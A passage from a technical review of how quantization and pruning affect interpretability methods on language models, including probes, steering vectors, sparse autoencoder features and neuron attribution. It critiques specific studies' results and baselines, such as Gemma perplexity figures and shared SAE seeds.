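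NF4 is a 4-bit format, and LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small matrices that it adds to the original weights. Quantization reduced the probes' performance only slightly, while fine-tuning reduced it much more. Retraining the probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in the 42 cases Duan checked, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than erased it. Duan suggests that quantization does less damage because it is designed to reproduce the original model's outputs, a constraint that fine-tuning lacks.

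The median losses under quantization, 0.2 to 0.6 points of AUC, are small, though larger than the average changes of at most 0.05 points that Khatri found from numerical noise. The evidence for GPTQ, AWQ and W8A8 comes from Qwen2.5-7B alone, because Duan had no such versions of Gemma. The 240 tests of GPTQ and AWQ are also far from independent, because the five probes for each layer were trained on overlapping samples. The eight large drops among those tests could all come from as few as two combinations of method, task and layer. Because these results are AUCs, they could also miss a shift that makes a fixed alarm threshold useless.

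Other work supports the conclusion that 4-bit models keep the information. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantized but Deceptive?* that probes still separated true statements from false ones inside 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ models, even when an instruction to lie made the models answer falsely. In *DECK* (2026), separate probes trained on the 16-bit and NF4 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave matching results. The two versions' last-layer hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, which corresponds to a perpendicular shift of about 20% of a hidden state's length. The bfloat16 noise in Khatri's experiment caused a shift of roughly 1%.

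There seems to be no published test of a frozen linear probe on a magnitude-pruned language model. The closest study is *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which applies frozen sparse autoencoders, another tool for reading hidden states, to pruned models.

### How far 4-bit rounding turns a direction

Researchers can also estimate a direction separately in each model and measure the angle between the two estimates. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) does this for steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. The cosine similarity with the 16-bit vector was 0.989–0.998 at INT8 and 0.945–0.990 at NF4, where it corresponds to rotations of 8° to 19°. In the two-number example, rotation multiplies a frozen probe's margin by the cosine, so the NF4 rotations would reduce the margin by at most about 5%. This agrees with the small losses Duan measured.

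A cosine below 1 doesn't by itself prove that the direction moved, because each estimate depends on a limited sample of prompts. Varshney calculates how well two estimates from separate halves of one sample should agree in a single, unchanged model:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ² / d

Here n is the number of prompts per class and d is the number of values in a hidden state. ρ is the distance between the class averages, divided by the typical spread within a class along one dimension. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, n was 89, d was 1,536 and ρ was about 61, so κ was 218 and the expected cosine was 0.982.

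In one small model, Varshney compared the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts at 16 bits with the same direction after simulated rounding to 4 and 8 bits. At 4 bits, the cosine between the two directions was 0.965, a turn of about 15°. This was more than sampling error, since directions computed from two halves of the sample within the 4-bit model had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. At 8 bits the cosine was 0.9999, and Varshney detected no turn. The test is conservative because both precisions used the same prompts and so shared much of their sampling error.

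*One Vector or Many?* (2026) compares frozen and refitted versions of a more complex steering method. Quantizing to INT8 changed the fitted steering by 2–3%, no more than refitting at full precision did. Quantizing to NF4 changed it two to four times as much as refitting at full precision. Both versions still removed 88–92% of the toxicity in the quantized models' outputs.

### A preregistered test of chosen directions

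Quantization could also move a model's hidden states along a direction while its average behaviour stays the same. An independent researcher preregistered a test of this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, with simulated round-to-nearest at 8, 4 and 3 bits. It followed an earlier experiment in which quantization hadn't changed the main measure of behaviour on average. The researcher trained one probe to predict when the model would leave a conversation, one to detect signs of distress, and a control probe to identify the task. All the versions then read identical text. The frozen probes had these AUCs:

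| Probe | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the conversation | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.936 |
| Distress | 0.842 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.745 |
| Task (control) | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.991 |

At 8 and 4 bits, none of the registered tests found a significant loss of accuracy, and they could have detected losses of 1.2 to 5 points. At 3 bits, the probe for leaving the conversation lost 15 points of accuracy but only 0.05 of AUC, which suggests that most of the damage was a shift in the probe's scores. But the 3-bit model was already broken, and its rate of invalid outputs was up 63 points.

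The researcher also had each version hold 600 new conversations in which the user kept rejecting its answers. By the end, the 4-bit model's hidden states were 0.53 units further along the distress direction than the 16-bit model's (p = 0.03) and 0.80 units further from the model's default assistant persona (p = 0.0002). Another language model judged the 4-bit model's replies to be more frustrated. About half of that increase was associated with longer and more repetitive replies, and the rest was not statistically significant. The 8-bit model differed little from the 16-bit model.

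The registered prediction was that at least one internal measure would change while its matching behaviour stayed the same, or the reverse, but this did not happen for any measure. At 4 bits, the distress-direction measure and the judge's ratings changed together. A second prediction, that repeated samples would vary more after quantization, also failed.

Most of the internal shift came from the words the 4-bit model wrote. When it read the 16-bit model's text instead, the shifts fell to 0.14 and 0.25. In a check added after the registered analysis, shifts along 32 random directions reached 0.18 on the same text, so the 0.14 could be general drift that isn't specific to distress. The experiment used one small model and one simple rounding method, so it can't show what GPTQ or AWQ would do.

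### Using probes to allocate bits

Zhou and colleagues gave more bits to the layers that most affected search margins. Another researcher tried using probes to choose the layers, starting with BERT-base and news text. Probes for parts of speech and short phrases worked best at layer 4, and a probe for names at layer 5. Rounding one layer at a time did the most damage at or just before these layers, and rounding later layers did none.

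The researcher then kept the layers each task seemed to need at 8 bits and reduced the others to 2, for an average of 5. On three new datasets, this kept 99–100% of full-precision accuracy. Using 5 bits for every layer kept 16–41%, and reversing which layers got 8 bits and which got 2 kept 2–41%. In Qwen2.5-3B, the three peaks were at layers 4, 8 and 11 of 36. Using the probes to allocate bits preserved the scores down to an average of about 3 bits, while equal allocation needed 8.

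The experiment was bound to find that later layers don't matter to the probe, because a hidden state at layer 4 depends only on the layers up to that point. Rounding layer 10 can't affect a probe that reads layer 4, but it can still ruin the text the model goes on to write. The comparison with equal allocation also overstates the method's advantage, because it used simple rounding, which did far more damage at 5 bits than better methods usually do at 4. The experiment used only one random seed, and the researcher doesn't expect the approach to help with broad tests such as general science questions, which draw on many properties at once.

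## What happens to sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of features from a model's hidden states without labels, whereas a probe tests for a property that someone chose in advance. Researchers work out afterwards what each SAE feature responds to, and they use the features to study, monitor and steer models. They nearly always train the SAE on a full-precision model, so the features may respond differently in a compressed copy.

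### How an SAE rewrites a hidden state

Language models seem to represent many more properties than their hidden states have dimensions, so each dimension helps to represent many properties. An SAE turns the hidden state h into a much longer vector z, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from z:

z = g(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function g produces the zeros in z. One common choice of g replaces negative values with zero, and another, TopK, keeps only the k largest values. Each entry of z is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction that feature adds to the rebuilt hidden state. Training brings ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping only a few features active. One widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, represents a hidden state of 2,304 numbers with 16,384 features.

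Suppose a toy sparse autoencoder has two features, one for each number in a two-number hidden state. Each feature's activation is the amount by which its number exceeds 0.5, or 0 if it doesn't. The hidden state (3, 1) gives activations of 2.5 and 0.5. If compression lowers both numbers by 0.6, the activations become 1.9 and 0, so the same error weakens the strong feature and turns the weak one off.

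Researchers have used SAEs to study compression in two ways. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, kept one SAE frozen, ran the original and quantized models on the same tokens, and compared each feature's activations. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó trained a separate SAE on each model and looked for features with nearly the same direction in both. Like a frozen probe, both methods can indicate that features were lost when compression has only rotated the hidden states.

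### Rounding from 8 bits to 4

Duan tested Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, a very small research model, using SAEs that other researchers had published. The compression was simulated round-to-nearest (RTN) with one scale for each output channel. If x_t is a feature's activation on token t in the full-precision model and y_t is its activation in the compressed one, the feature's score is the correlation

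c = Σ(x_t − x̄)(y_t − ȳ) / √( Σ(x_t − x̄)² · Σ(y_t − ȳ)² )

A feature survives if c is above 0.9, is degraded if c is between 0.5 and 0.9, and is damaged if c is below 0.5. Duan counted only features active on more than one token in a thousand, which left 5,688 in Pythia and 7,144 in Gemma.

If compression adds independent noise r times as large as a feature's normal variation, then c = 1/√(1 + r²). A feature therefore no longer counts as surviving once the noise reaches about half its normal variation, and it counts as damaged at about 1.7 times that variation. But correlation is unaffected by scale. If compression halved every activation, c would still be 1, but a monitor that raises an alarm when an activation exceeds a fixed threshold would miss many cases.

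| Bits | Pythia: change in perplexity | Pythia: survived | Pythia: damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity | Gemma: survived | Gemma: damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | 0% | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | 0% | −5.6% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | 1.0% | +4.0% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | 12.6% | +17.7% | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +371% | 14.5% | 37.7% | +46.1% | 12.4% | 54.7% |

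The paper's headline result is for Gemma at 7 bits, where perplexity improved by 5.6% while 18.7% of the features degraded. At 6 bits, only about half the features survived, although perplexity worsened by only 4%. When Duan measured perplexity with longer contexts, it improved at 6 bits too.

Removing one bit from each of Gemma's weights roughly doubles the average rounding error, which rises from 1.2% of a typical weight at 8 bits to 21% at 4. Features differ in strength, so they fall below 0.9 at different levels of error, much as in the toy example. Duan used only the features' activations in the full-precision model to predict which would survive 6-bit rounding, with an AUC of 0.92 for Pythia and 0.97 for Gemma. The best single predictor was a feature's highest activation. In Gemma, 92% of features in the top quarter by this measure survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter.

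The survival rate depends heavily on the threshold for counting a feature as having survived. For Pythia at 6 bits, it is 80% with a threshold of 0.8, 62% with 0.9 and 44% with 0.95. The choice of layer matters even more. The main Pythia results come from layer 4, but Duan also tested layer 2, where 99.95% of features survived at 6 bits. At 5 bits, 94.7% of layer 2 features survived even though perplexity rose by 71%. Duan treats the layer 2 results as confirmation that the pattern holds at both layers, but the survival rates at the two layers are very different. Like a probe, an SAE can't detect damage in later layers, so a high survival rate at one layer doesn't show that the whole model is undamaged.

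### Rounding and pruning weaken the same features

Duan also pruned both models by magnitude until their perplexity was close to that of the 6-bit versions. This took a sparsity of 17.5% for Pythia and about 16% for Gemma. Duan then measured the overlap between the features each method lost, meaning those with c of 0.9 or less:

overlap = features lost under both methods / features lost under at least one

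The overlap was 0.86 in Pythia and 0.79 in Gemma. If the two methods had lost features independently, it would have been about 0.24 in Pythia and 0.37 in Gemma. Pruning lost more of Gemma's features than rounding did (61.4% against 48.7%), so the highest possible overlap was 0.79, and pruning lost practically every feature that rounding lost. Ranking all the features by how far their correlation fell gave nearly the same order for both methods, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

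The simplest explanation is that rounding and pruning both add something like general noise, which obscures weak features first. If so, random noise should produce the same ranking, but Duan compared only those two methods. Similarly, Felicio found that very different kinds of disturbance changed about the same number of top tokens in the outputs at a given KL divergence.

### Gemma's baseline perplexity

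The problem with the headline result is its baseline, a full-precision Gemma model that performed much worse in Duan's tests than in another study. Duan measured its perplexity at 459 with the text split into blocks of 256 tokens, and at 46 with a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 8.71 for the same model on the same collection of Wikipedia articles. After Wanda had removed half the model's weights, its perplexity was 13.44, still far better than either of Duan's figures for the unpruned model.

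Short blocks do raise perplexity, because the first tokens in each block have little context, but they can't explain a gap this large. Borobia and colleagues also used 256-token passages, and they included a Llama model. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, give figures for two of the same models, measured on 8-bit copies:

| Full-precision model | Borobia and colleagues | Duan | Other published value |
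|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 17.7 | | 10.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 64.2 | | 10.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 410 | 459 or 46 | 8.7 |

Llama's perplexity is less than twice the published value, and short passages could plausibly explain the difference. In the same experiments, Gemma 3's perplexity is six times the published value and Gemma 2's is 47 times. The problem seems specific to the Gemma models and probably affected both papers.

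A likely cause is a missing start token, a special token that marks the beginning of a text. An attention step has to distribute all its weight over the available tokens, even when none of them is relevant. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) describes how models handle this by putting most of the weight on the first token, which then contributes very little. In small models trained with a fixed start token, leaving it out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). Models trained without a fixed start token performed equally well with or without it.

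Gemma 2 appears to depend on its start token. A chat version of the 9-billion-parameter model received suspiciously low scores on a public leaderboard. In Hugging Face's *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, the leaderboard's staff say this was most likely because their software didn't add the token for Gemma 2. The same mistake is easy to make when measuring perplexity. If the software adds one start token to a long text and then cuts the text into blocks, only the first block has it.

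Duan doesn't say whether the blocks had start tokens, so this is an inference, but the perplexity results fit it. The improvement at 7 bits wasn't due to chance, since it was between 6.3% and 6.7% in five samples of text. In Duan's search for a matching sparsity, pruning a tenth of Gemma's weights also seems to have lowered perplexity by about 4%, while pruning a tenth of Pythia's raised it by 3%. If two unrelated kinds of damage both improve a model's predictions, the predictions were probably flawed to begin with.

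This undermines the claim that perplexity can improve while features degrade. Duan observed it in a model that was working badly, and the perplexity of a properly working Gemma might well get slightly worse at 7 bits. The survival rates may also be inaccurate, because they come from hidden states recorded in the same 256-token blocks. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that changing one word in a text disturbed the hidden states of Gemma 7B much more when the start token was missing. If rounding errors spread in the same way, Duan's figures overstate how many features a properly working Gemma would lose.

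The Pythia results support a weaker version of the claim. At 7 bits, perplexity rose by 2.3%, which many testers would accept, yet 13.7% of the features at layer 4 degraded, though none did at layer 2. At 6 bits and below, perplexity rose by more than most people would accept.

We can't conclude much from this about the methods people use at 4 bits, because Duan didn't test GPTQ, AWQ or SmoothQuant. Duan's 4-bit rounding multiplied Pythia's perplexity by almost five, while the 4-bit methods that Ye and colleagues tested raised Llama-3.1-8B's by about 10% at most. We therefore expect far more than 14.5% of features to survive those methods, but confirming this would require repeating Duan's experiment on a model compressed with GPTQ or AWQ.

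### Magnitude pruning against Wanda

Borobia and colleagues compared magnitude pruning with Wanda on the three models in the table of baselines. They trained TopK SAEs on a layer near the middle of each model. Each SAE had eight times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, with 64 features active at once. They counted a feature of the original model as surviving if it and a feature of the pruned model were each other's closest match and the cosine similarity between their directions was at least 0.7, which is an angle of about 45° or less.

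| Model and sparsity | Perplexity, magnitude | Perplexity, Wanda | Survival, magnitude | Survival, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 20% | 94 | 286 | 73.2% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 30% | 333 | 822 | 52.1% | 66.9% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 60% | over a million | 110,751 | 1.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% | 2,359 | 489 | 21.3% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 50% | 2,583 | 53 | 51.1% | 71.1% |

More features survive under Wanda in every row. But in Borobia and colleagues' figures for Gemma 3 1B, Wanda gives worse perplexity than magnitude pruning at 20%, 30% and 40% sparsity. At 30%, perplexity is 822 with Wanda and 333 with magnitude pruning. This contradicts their statement that Wanda consistently gives better perplexity at the same sparsity. It is also strange because Wanda did far better than magnitude pruning in the tests by Sun and colleagues.

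One possible explanation is that Wanda preserved the layers up to layer 12, where Borobia and colleagues measured feature survival, and ruined the later ones. They report that two runs at layer 18 of Gemma 3 failed because the activations were too large for the 16-bit number format they used. If the same overflow corrupted the input sizes that Wanda relies on in the deeper layers, Wanda would have removed the wrong weights there. The paper doesn't give enough detail to check this.

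Whatever the cause, these rows show that feature survival is not a reliable test of whether the model works. Wanda kept two-thirds of Gemma 3's features at 30% sparsity, but the pruned model could hardly predict text. Magnitude pruning kept half of Llama's features, but the pruned model had a perplexity of 2,583.

### Two SAEs with the same random start

The features an SAE learns depend heavily on the random weights it starts from. When Borobia and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model from different random seeds, only 1.1–3.9% of the features matched. They use this match rate as a noise floor. Survival rates of 50–80% are 18 to 29 times higher, so they conclude that the survival rates reflect real effects of pruning.

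If a second SAE trained on the unpruned model recovers only about 3% of the features, a 67% match with a pruned model can't come from the hidden states alone, because no pruned model's hidden states can be closer to the original's than the original's own. Borobia and colleagues used seed 0 as the reference for comparing models. They presumably used it for the SAEs on both sides, since different seeds should have given a match of only a few percent. Two SAEs that start from identical weights and then see similar data will end up with many similar features. The survival rates therefore depend partly on the choice of seed, which is unrelated to pruning.

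The ranking of the two methods is more reliable. Their SAEs were trained with the same seed, so the SAE that stayed closer to the original model's was probably trained on hidden states that were also closer to the original's. But "67% of features survived" doesn't mean that 67% of what the model represents is intact. A fairer test would match SAEs with different seeds across the original and pruned models, then compare that match rate with the rate for different seeds on the original model alone. Borobia and colleagues trained three to five SAEs for each condition, so they could have run this test.

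Sharing a seed could also affect their most surprising finding, which is that rarely active features survive better than frequent ones. They divided the original model's features into five groups by how often each was active:

| Model and pruning | Survival, rarest fifth | Survival, most frequent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, magnitude, 30% | 76.0% | 14.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 30% | 85.2% | 35.1% |
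| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda, 50% | 65.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda, 30% | 86.7% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda, 50% | 91.3% | 22.9% |

In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest group of features to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that frequent features carry generic information and rely on weights that many features share, so removing weights is more likely to disrupt them. The pattern could also come from how the SAEs are trained. Under TopK, training mostly adjusts a feature when that feature is active, so a rare feature gets few adjustments and may stay close to its random starting direction. If both SAEs started from the same weights, their rare features would match simply because neither had moved far.

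Duan's results suggest that the shared seed is not the complete explanation. Duan used a single frozen SAE, so there was no second SAE to share a seed with, and frequent features still did worse in both models, under both rounding and pruning. However, Duan leaves out the very rare features and finds that a feature's peak activation matters more than how often it is active. The pattern is probably real, but the shared seed may account for much of the gap in the table.

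### Official SAEs on pruned models

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so reusing an existing one after compression would be useful. Borobia and colleagues applied Google's published Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on the original models, to the pruned ones. They measured the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared error of the reconstructed hidden states divided by the hidden states' total variance. It is zero when the reconstruction is perfect.

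| Pruning | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.011 | 0.267 |
| Wanda, 30% | 0.016 | 0.283 |
| Wanda, 50% | 0.024 | 0.373 |
| Magnitude, 30% | 0.024 | 0.369 |
| Magnitude, 50% | 0.077 | 0.533 |

The paper concludes that official sparse autoencoders remain usable after Wanda pruning up to 50% sparsity, with less than 0.025 of the variance unexplained "for Gemma models". That figure holds only for Gemma 3, since the unexplained fraction for Gemma 2 at 50% sparsity is 0.373.

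The Gemma 3 figure is also less reassuring than it looks. Pruning with Wanda to 50% sparsity had raised the model's perplexity to 34,020, so the SAE was accurately reconstructing the hidden states of a model that no longer worked. Like CKA, this measure gives most weight to directions with large variance, so an SAE can score well by reconstructing a few very large values accurately. Borobia and colleagues' own SAEs, which first rescaled every dimension to the same variance, left 0.367 of the variance unexplained on the unpruned Gemma 3. The scores aren't directly comparable, but we would expect this gap if a few dimensions dominated.

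A good reconstruction also doesn't show that a feature still means the same thing, because the SAE might rebuild a hidden state equally well from a different set of active features. Someone who relies on a particular feature needs to compare its activations on the same text in the original and compressed models, as Duan did.

### Do the surviving features matter more?

We might hope that compression spares the features a model relies on most. Borobia and colleagues tested this on the 100 features that had matched best between the original and pruned models and the 100 that had matched worst. For each feature, they encoded the hidden state with the SAE, set that feature to zero, put the rebuilt hidden state back into the model and measured the KL divergence from the model's normal output. These are the averages over 64 passages:

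| Model | Best-matched features | Worst-matched features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, original | 0.695 | 0.696 |
| Gemma 3 1B, Wanda 30% | 0.268 | 0.266 |
| Gemma 2 2B, original | 0.907 | 0.896 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Wanda 30% | 0.684 | 0.686 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, original | 0.497 | 0.498 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Wanda 30% | 0.565 | 0.566 |

The groups never differ by more than 1.2%. Borobia and colleagues conclude that a feature's survival doesn't predict its causal importance.

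The values are suspiciously large as well as equal. Most 4-bit models in Felicio's tests had a KL divergence below 0.25, and it would be odd if removing one feature out of thousands changed the output two or three times as much as rounding every weight. Most of the effect probably comes from reconstruction error. Each test replaced the real hidden state with the SAE's reconstruction, which left 35–41% of the variance unexplained in these models. Setting a feature to zero has no effect in a passage where it is already inactive, so its score there would consist entirely of reconstruction error.

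Subtracting the KL divergence of a reconstruction with nothing removed would isolate the feature's own effect, but Borobia and colleagues don't report that divergence. Survival and importance may still be unrelated, but this experiment probably couldn't have detected a relationship if there was one.

### Are features the right unit?

SAE features are learned through training, and there are well-known reasons to doubt that they match the units a model computes with. Larger SAEs often split one feature into several narrower ones. A specific feature can also absorb part of a general one, so a feature for "words starting with S" might fail to activate on "snake" because a snake feature already covers that case. Every SAE also leaves some error that its features don't account for.

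These flaws affect the survival counts. Suppose an SAE has two nearly identical features for legal language, and a tiny shift in the hidden state moves some of the activation from one to the other. Both correlations could fall below 0.9 even though the model represents legal language as well as before, and the count would then overstate the loss. The count could also understate the loss, because information in the SAE's error term could disappear without affecting any feature.

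Some recent work has gone back to individual neurons, the values inside a feed-forward step before the model projects them back into the hidden state. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects takes about as few neurons as SAE features. Neurons also make it easier to compare a compressed model with its original, because quantization and unstructured pruning don't reorder them. Neuron 500 in a given layer is the same unit in both models, so nobody has to train or match anything. But neurons cover only the feed-forward steps, while an SAE can read the whole hidden state, including what the attention steps add.

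The objection matters less for a frozen SAE than for a pair of separately trained ones. A frozen SAE is a fixed function, so if it gives different activations for the same tokens, the hidden states must have changed, whether or not its features correspond to anything the model uses. To check that the measurement doesn't create differences, Duan compared the full-precision Pythia model with itself, and every correlation was 1 to six decimal places.

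A safety team that monitors a model through 20 SAE features loses part of its monitoring if five of them stop tracking what they used to after compression. The survival rate across thousands of other features is almost irrelevant to that team. The team can check its own 20 by running the original and compressed models on the same text.

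## Neuron attribution and experiments that remove or restore parts

Probes and sparse autoencoders show what someone can read from a hidden state, but not what the model uses to produce its answer. To study that, researchers use attribution to estimate how much each part of the model contributed to a given output. They also intervene on the model by removing a part, or restoring it to its original precision, and measuring how the output changes.

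### Counting influential neurons

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted neurons in six models before and after quantizing them to 8 and 4 bits with the widely used bitsandbytes library. They examined the first, middle and last layers.

Quantization hardly changed the share of dead neurons, which stay at or near zero on every text. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, the share was 23.35% at 16 bits, 23.45% at 8 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. In the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, it never exceeded 0.05%.

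To find influential neurons, they used integrated gradients. This method moves a layer's activations gradually from a baseline x⁰, usually zero, to their real values x, and tracks the model's score F for its answer:

attribution of neuron j = (x_j − x_j⁰) × average of ∂F/∂x_j along the way

A neuron counted as influential if its attribution was more than 80% of the highest in its layer on at least one question. The questions came from BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test. These are the totals over the three layers:

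| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 |

At 4 bits, the count rises in three models and falls in two. Singh and Sajjad see no drastic change that would discourage people from using quantization.

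Such counts could miss a lot because they don't show which neurons are influential. If 8-bit rounding had replaced all 1,280 of Llama-2-7B's influential neurons with 1,279 different ones, the table would look the same. The totals also don't show how the count changed in each layer. Almost all of Mistral's drop at 4 bits comes from the first layer, where the count fell from 513 to 142.

Another problem is that the cutoff depends on the strongest neuron. Suppose three neurons have attributions of 10, 9 and 8.5. The cutoff is 8, so all three count. If the highest attribution rises to 12, the cutoff becomes 9.6, and the other two neurons drop out even though their attributions haven't changed.

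The share of dead neurons is an even weaker sign of damage. At 8 bits, Phi-2's accuracy on film reviews fell by 17%, but the share of dead neurons in its first layer rose only from 21.51% to 21.52%.

In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much each neuron raised the log-probability of the right answer to a factual question. They counted the neurons above a fixed cutoff, the 300th-highest value in the full-precision model. After quantization with GPTQ, AWQ or bitsandbytes, fewer neurons in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B exceeded it, especially in the last layers. However, accuracy had dropped noticeably on the four kinds of fact they examined, so we would expect neurons to contribute less to the right answer. They describe the overall loss of factual recall as modest.

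### Explanations that change while predictions hold

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, asked whether a quantized model bases its answers on the same evidence as the original. They studied five image classifiers, not language models, on two simple tasks, telling pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles. They quantized the weights to 8 and 4 bits with GPFQ, which, like GPTQ, is designed to preserve each layer's output.

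They made a heatmap of each image's important regions in two ways. Grad-CAM calculates which regions in the network's last convolutional layer most affect the score for a class. LIME hides random parts of the image and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the score. These are the average correlations between heatmaps from the original and quantized networks:

| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
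|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.977 | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.982 | 0.958 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.878 | 0.715 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.811 | 0.748 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.670 | 0.593 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

Accuracy fell only marginally, according to Rabbi and colleagues, yet for EfficientNet-B0 the LIME heatmaps had almost nothing in common at 4 bits.

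Another test checked whether the heatmaps marked the regions that mattered to the network. If they did, the network's confidence should fall quickly when those regions are removed and rise quickly when they are restored. For most networks, quantization hardly changed the difference between the two confidence curves. For EfficientNet-B0 with LIME, the difference was 0.156 at full precision and 0.141 at 4 bits, so two very different heatmaps explained the predictions about equally well. One possible reason is that an image often contains more evidence than a classifier needs. For example, either wheel may be enough to identify a bicycle, and quantization may shift the emphasis from one to the other.

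Some of the low correlations may reflect poor explanations. LIME scored only 0.056 on the same test for the full-precision MobileNetV2, so its heatmaps gave little information about what that network used even before quantization. Comparing two LIME runs on one unchanged network would show how much the heatmaps vary by chance.

*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) provides some related evidence for language models. In a small experiment, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models identified the parts of the input that had mattered for their answers. After quantization with GPTQ, AWQ or bitsandbytes, these explanations became less faithful on average, especially in smaller models. But a model's explanation of its own answer may be wrong at any precision, so this doesn't show that the computation behind the answer changed.

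### Weak signals and broken computation

Interventions give stronger evidence than attribution because researchers change the model and observe the result. In ablation, they remove a part, usually by setting its output to zero. In activation patching, they copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another. For compressed models, they can copy a hidden state from the original into the compressed version and see whether this restores the right answer.

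Zhou, Cao and colleagues (*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, 2026) used both methods on models quantized with real GPTQ, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. The models completed factual sentences such as "The capital of France is". Full-precision Llama completed 7,777 of them correctly, and the 4-bit version got 2,116 of those (27%) wrong. For Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the share was about 12%. Llama's MMLU score fell only from 63.4% to 61.4%. The 27% doesn't count any facts that only the 4-bit model got right, so the net loss would be smaller.

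They conclude that quantized models fail in two different ways. In signal degradation, the model still computes the answer in the usual way, but accumulated rounding error makes the result too weak to win. In computation collapse, important parts stop working and the information disappears in the early layers. They tell the two apart with several tests, one of which is the logit lens. It multiplies a hidden state from an intermediate layer by the output matrix to see which token the model favours at that point. These are the results for facts that the 4-bit Llama got wrong:

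| Test | 4-bit GPTQ | 2-bit GPTQ |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer's probability under the logit lens | Rises in later layers, but less than in the original | Near zero at every layer |
| Copying in the original's early hidden state for the subject ("France") | Raises the right answer's probability | Has almost no effect |
| Share of feed-forward gates that switch sign | Low | Over 30% |
| Overlap of the most active 1% of neurons with the original's | High | About 0.1 |
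| Cosine similarity of feed-forward outputs | About 0.8 | Near zero |

The patching result is the most informative. The 4-bit model can still produce the right answer when given a good hidden state, so its later layers work, but the 2-bit model cannot.

AWQ showed the same pattern, with degradation at 4 and 3 bits and collapse at 2. The boundary between degradation and collapse is not sharp, because Llama with 3-bit GPTQ kept its primary directions but its score on the GSM8K math benchmark fell from 56.8% to 10.2%.

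4-bit AWQ also failed on most of the facts that 4-bit GPTQ lost, getting 28% of those 2,116 right. If AWQ had lost facts independently of GPTQ and at a similar rate, it would have got about 73% of them right. Some facts therefore seem fragile under either method, much as rounding and pruning weakened the same SAE features in Duan's experiments.

### Which repairs work

Zhou, Cao and colleagues repaired the 4-bit models without training. In Llama and Mistral, they kept the first two layers at 8 bits. In Qwen and Gemma, where the harm was spread more evenly, they protected groups of weights with unusually extreme values. They then found the layer at which the logit lens was most confident and amplified its token scores. These are the shares of lost facts that each model regained:

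| Model | Extra precision only | With amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 75.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 79.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.9% | 64.1% |

The test contained only facts that the 4-bit model had got wrong, so accuracy started at 0%. Almost any change to the model would recover a few near-ties. Switching Llama from GPTQ to AWQ recovered 28% without extra precision, so the 68% recovered by protecting two layers is clearly more than an arbitrary change would produce, but the 34% for Gemma may not be. A complete test would also count the correct answers that each repair makes wrong.

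Neither protecting sensitive parts nor adding a small correction matrix restored the 2-bit models. Rounding only the first few layers already caused severe damage. On facts that Llama got right at both 16 and 4 bits, rounding its first layer to 2 bits cut accuracy from 100% to 65%. Rounding the first two layers cut it to 42%, and rounding the first six cut it to 2.5%. In each case, all later layers stayed at full precision.

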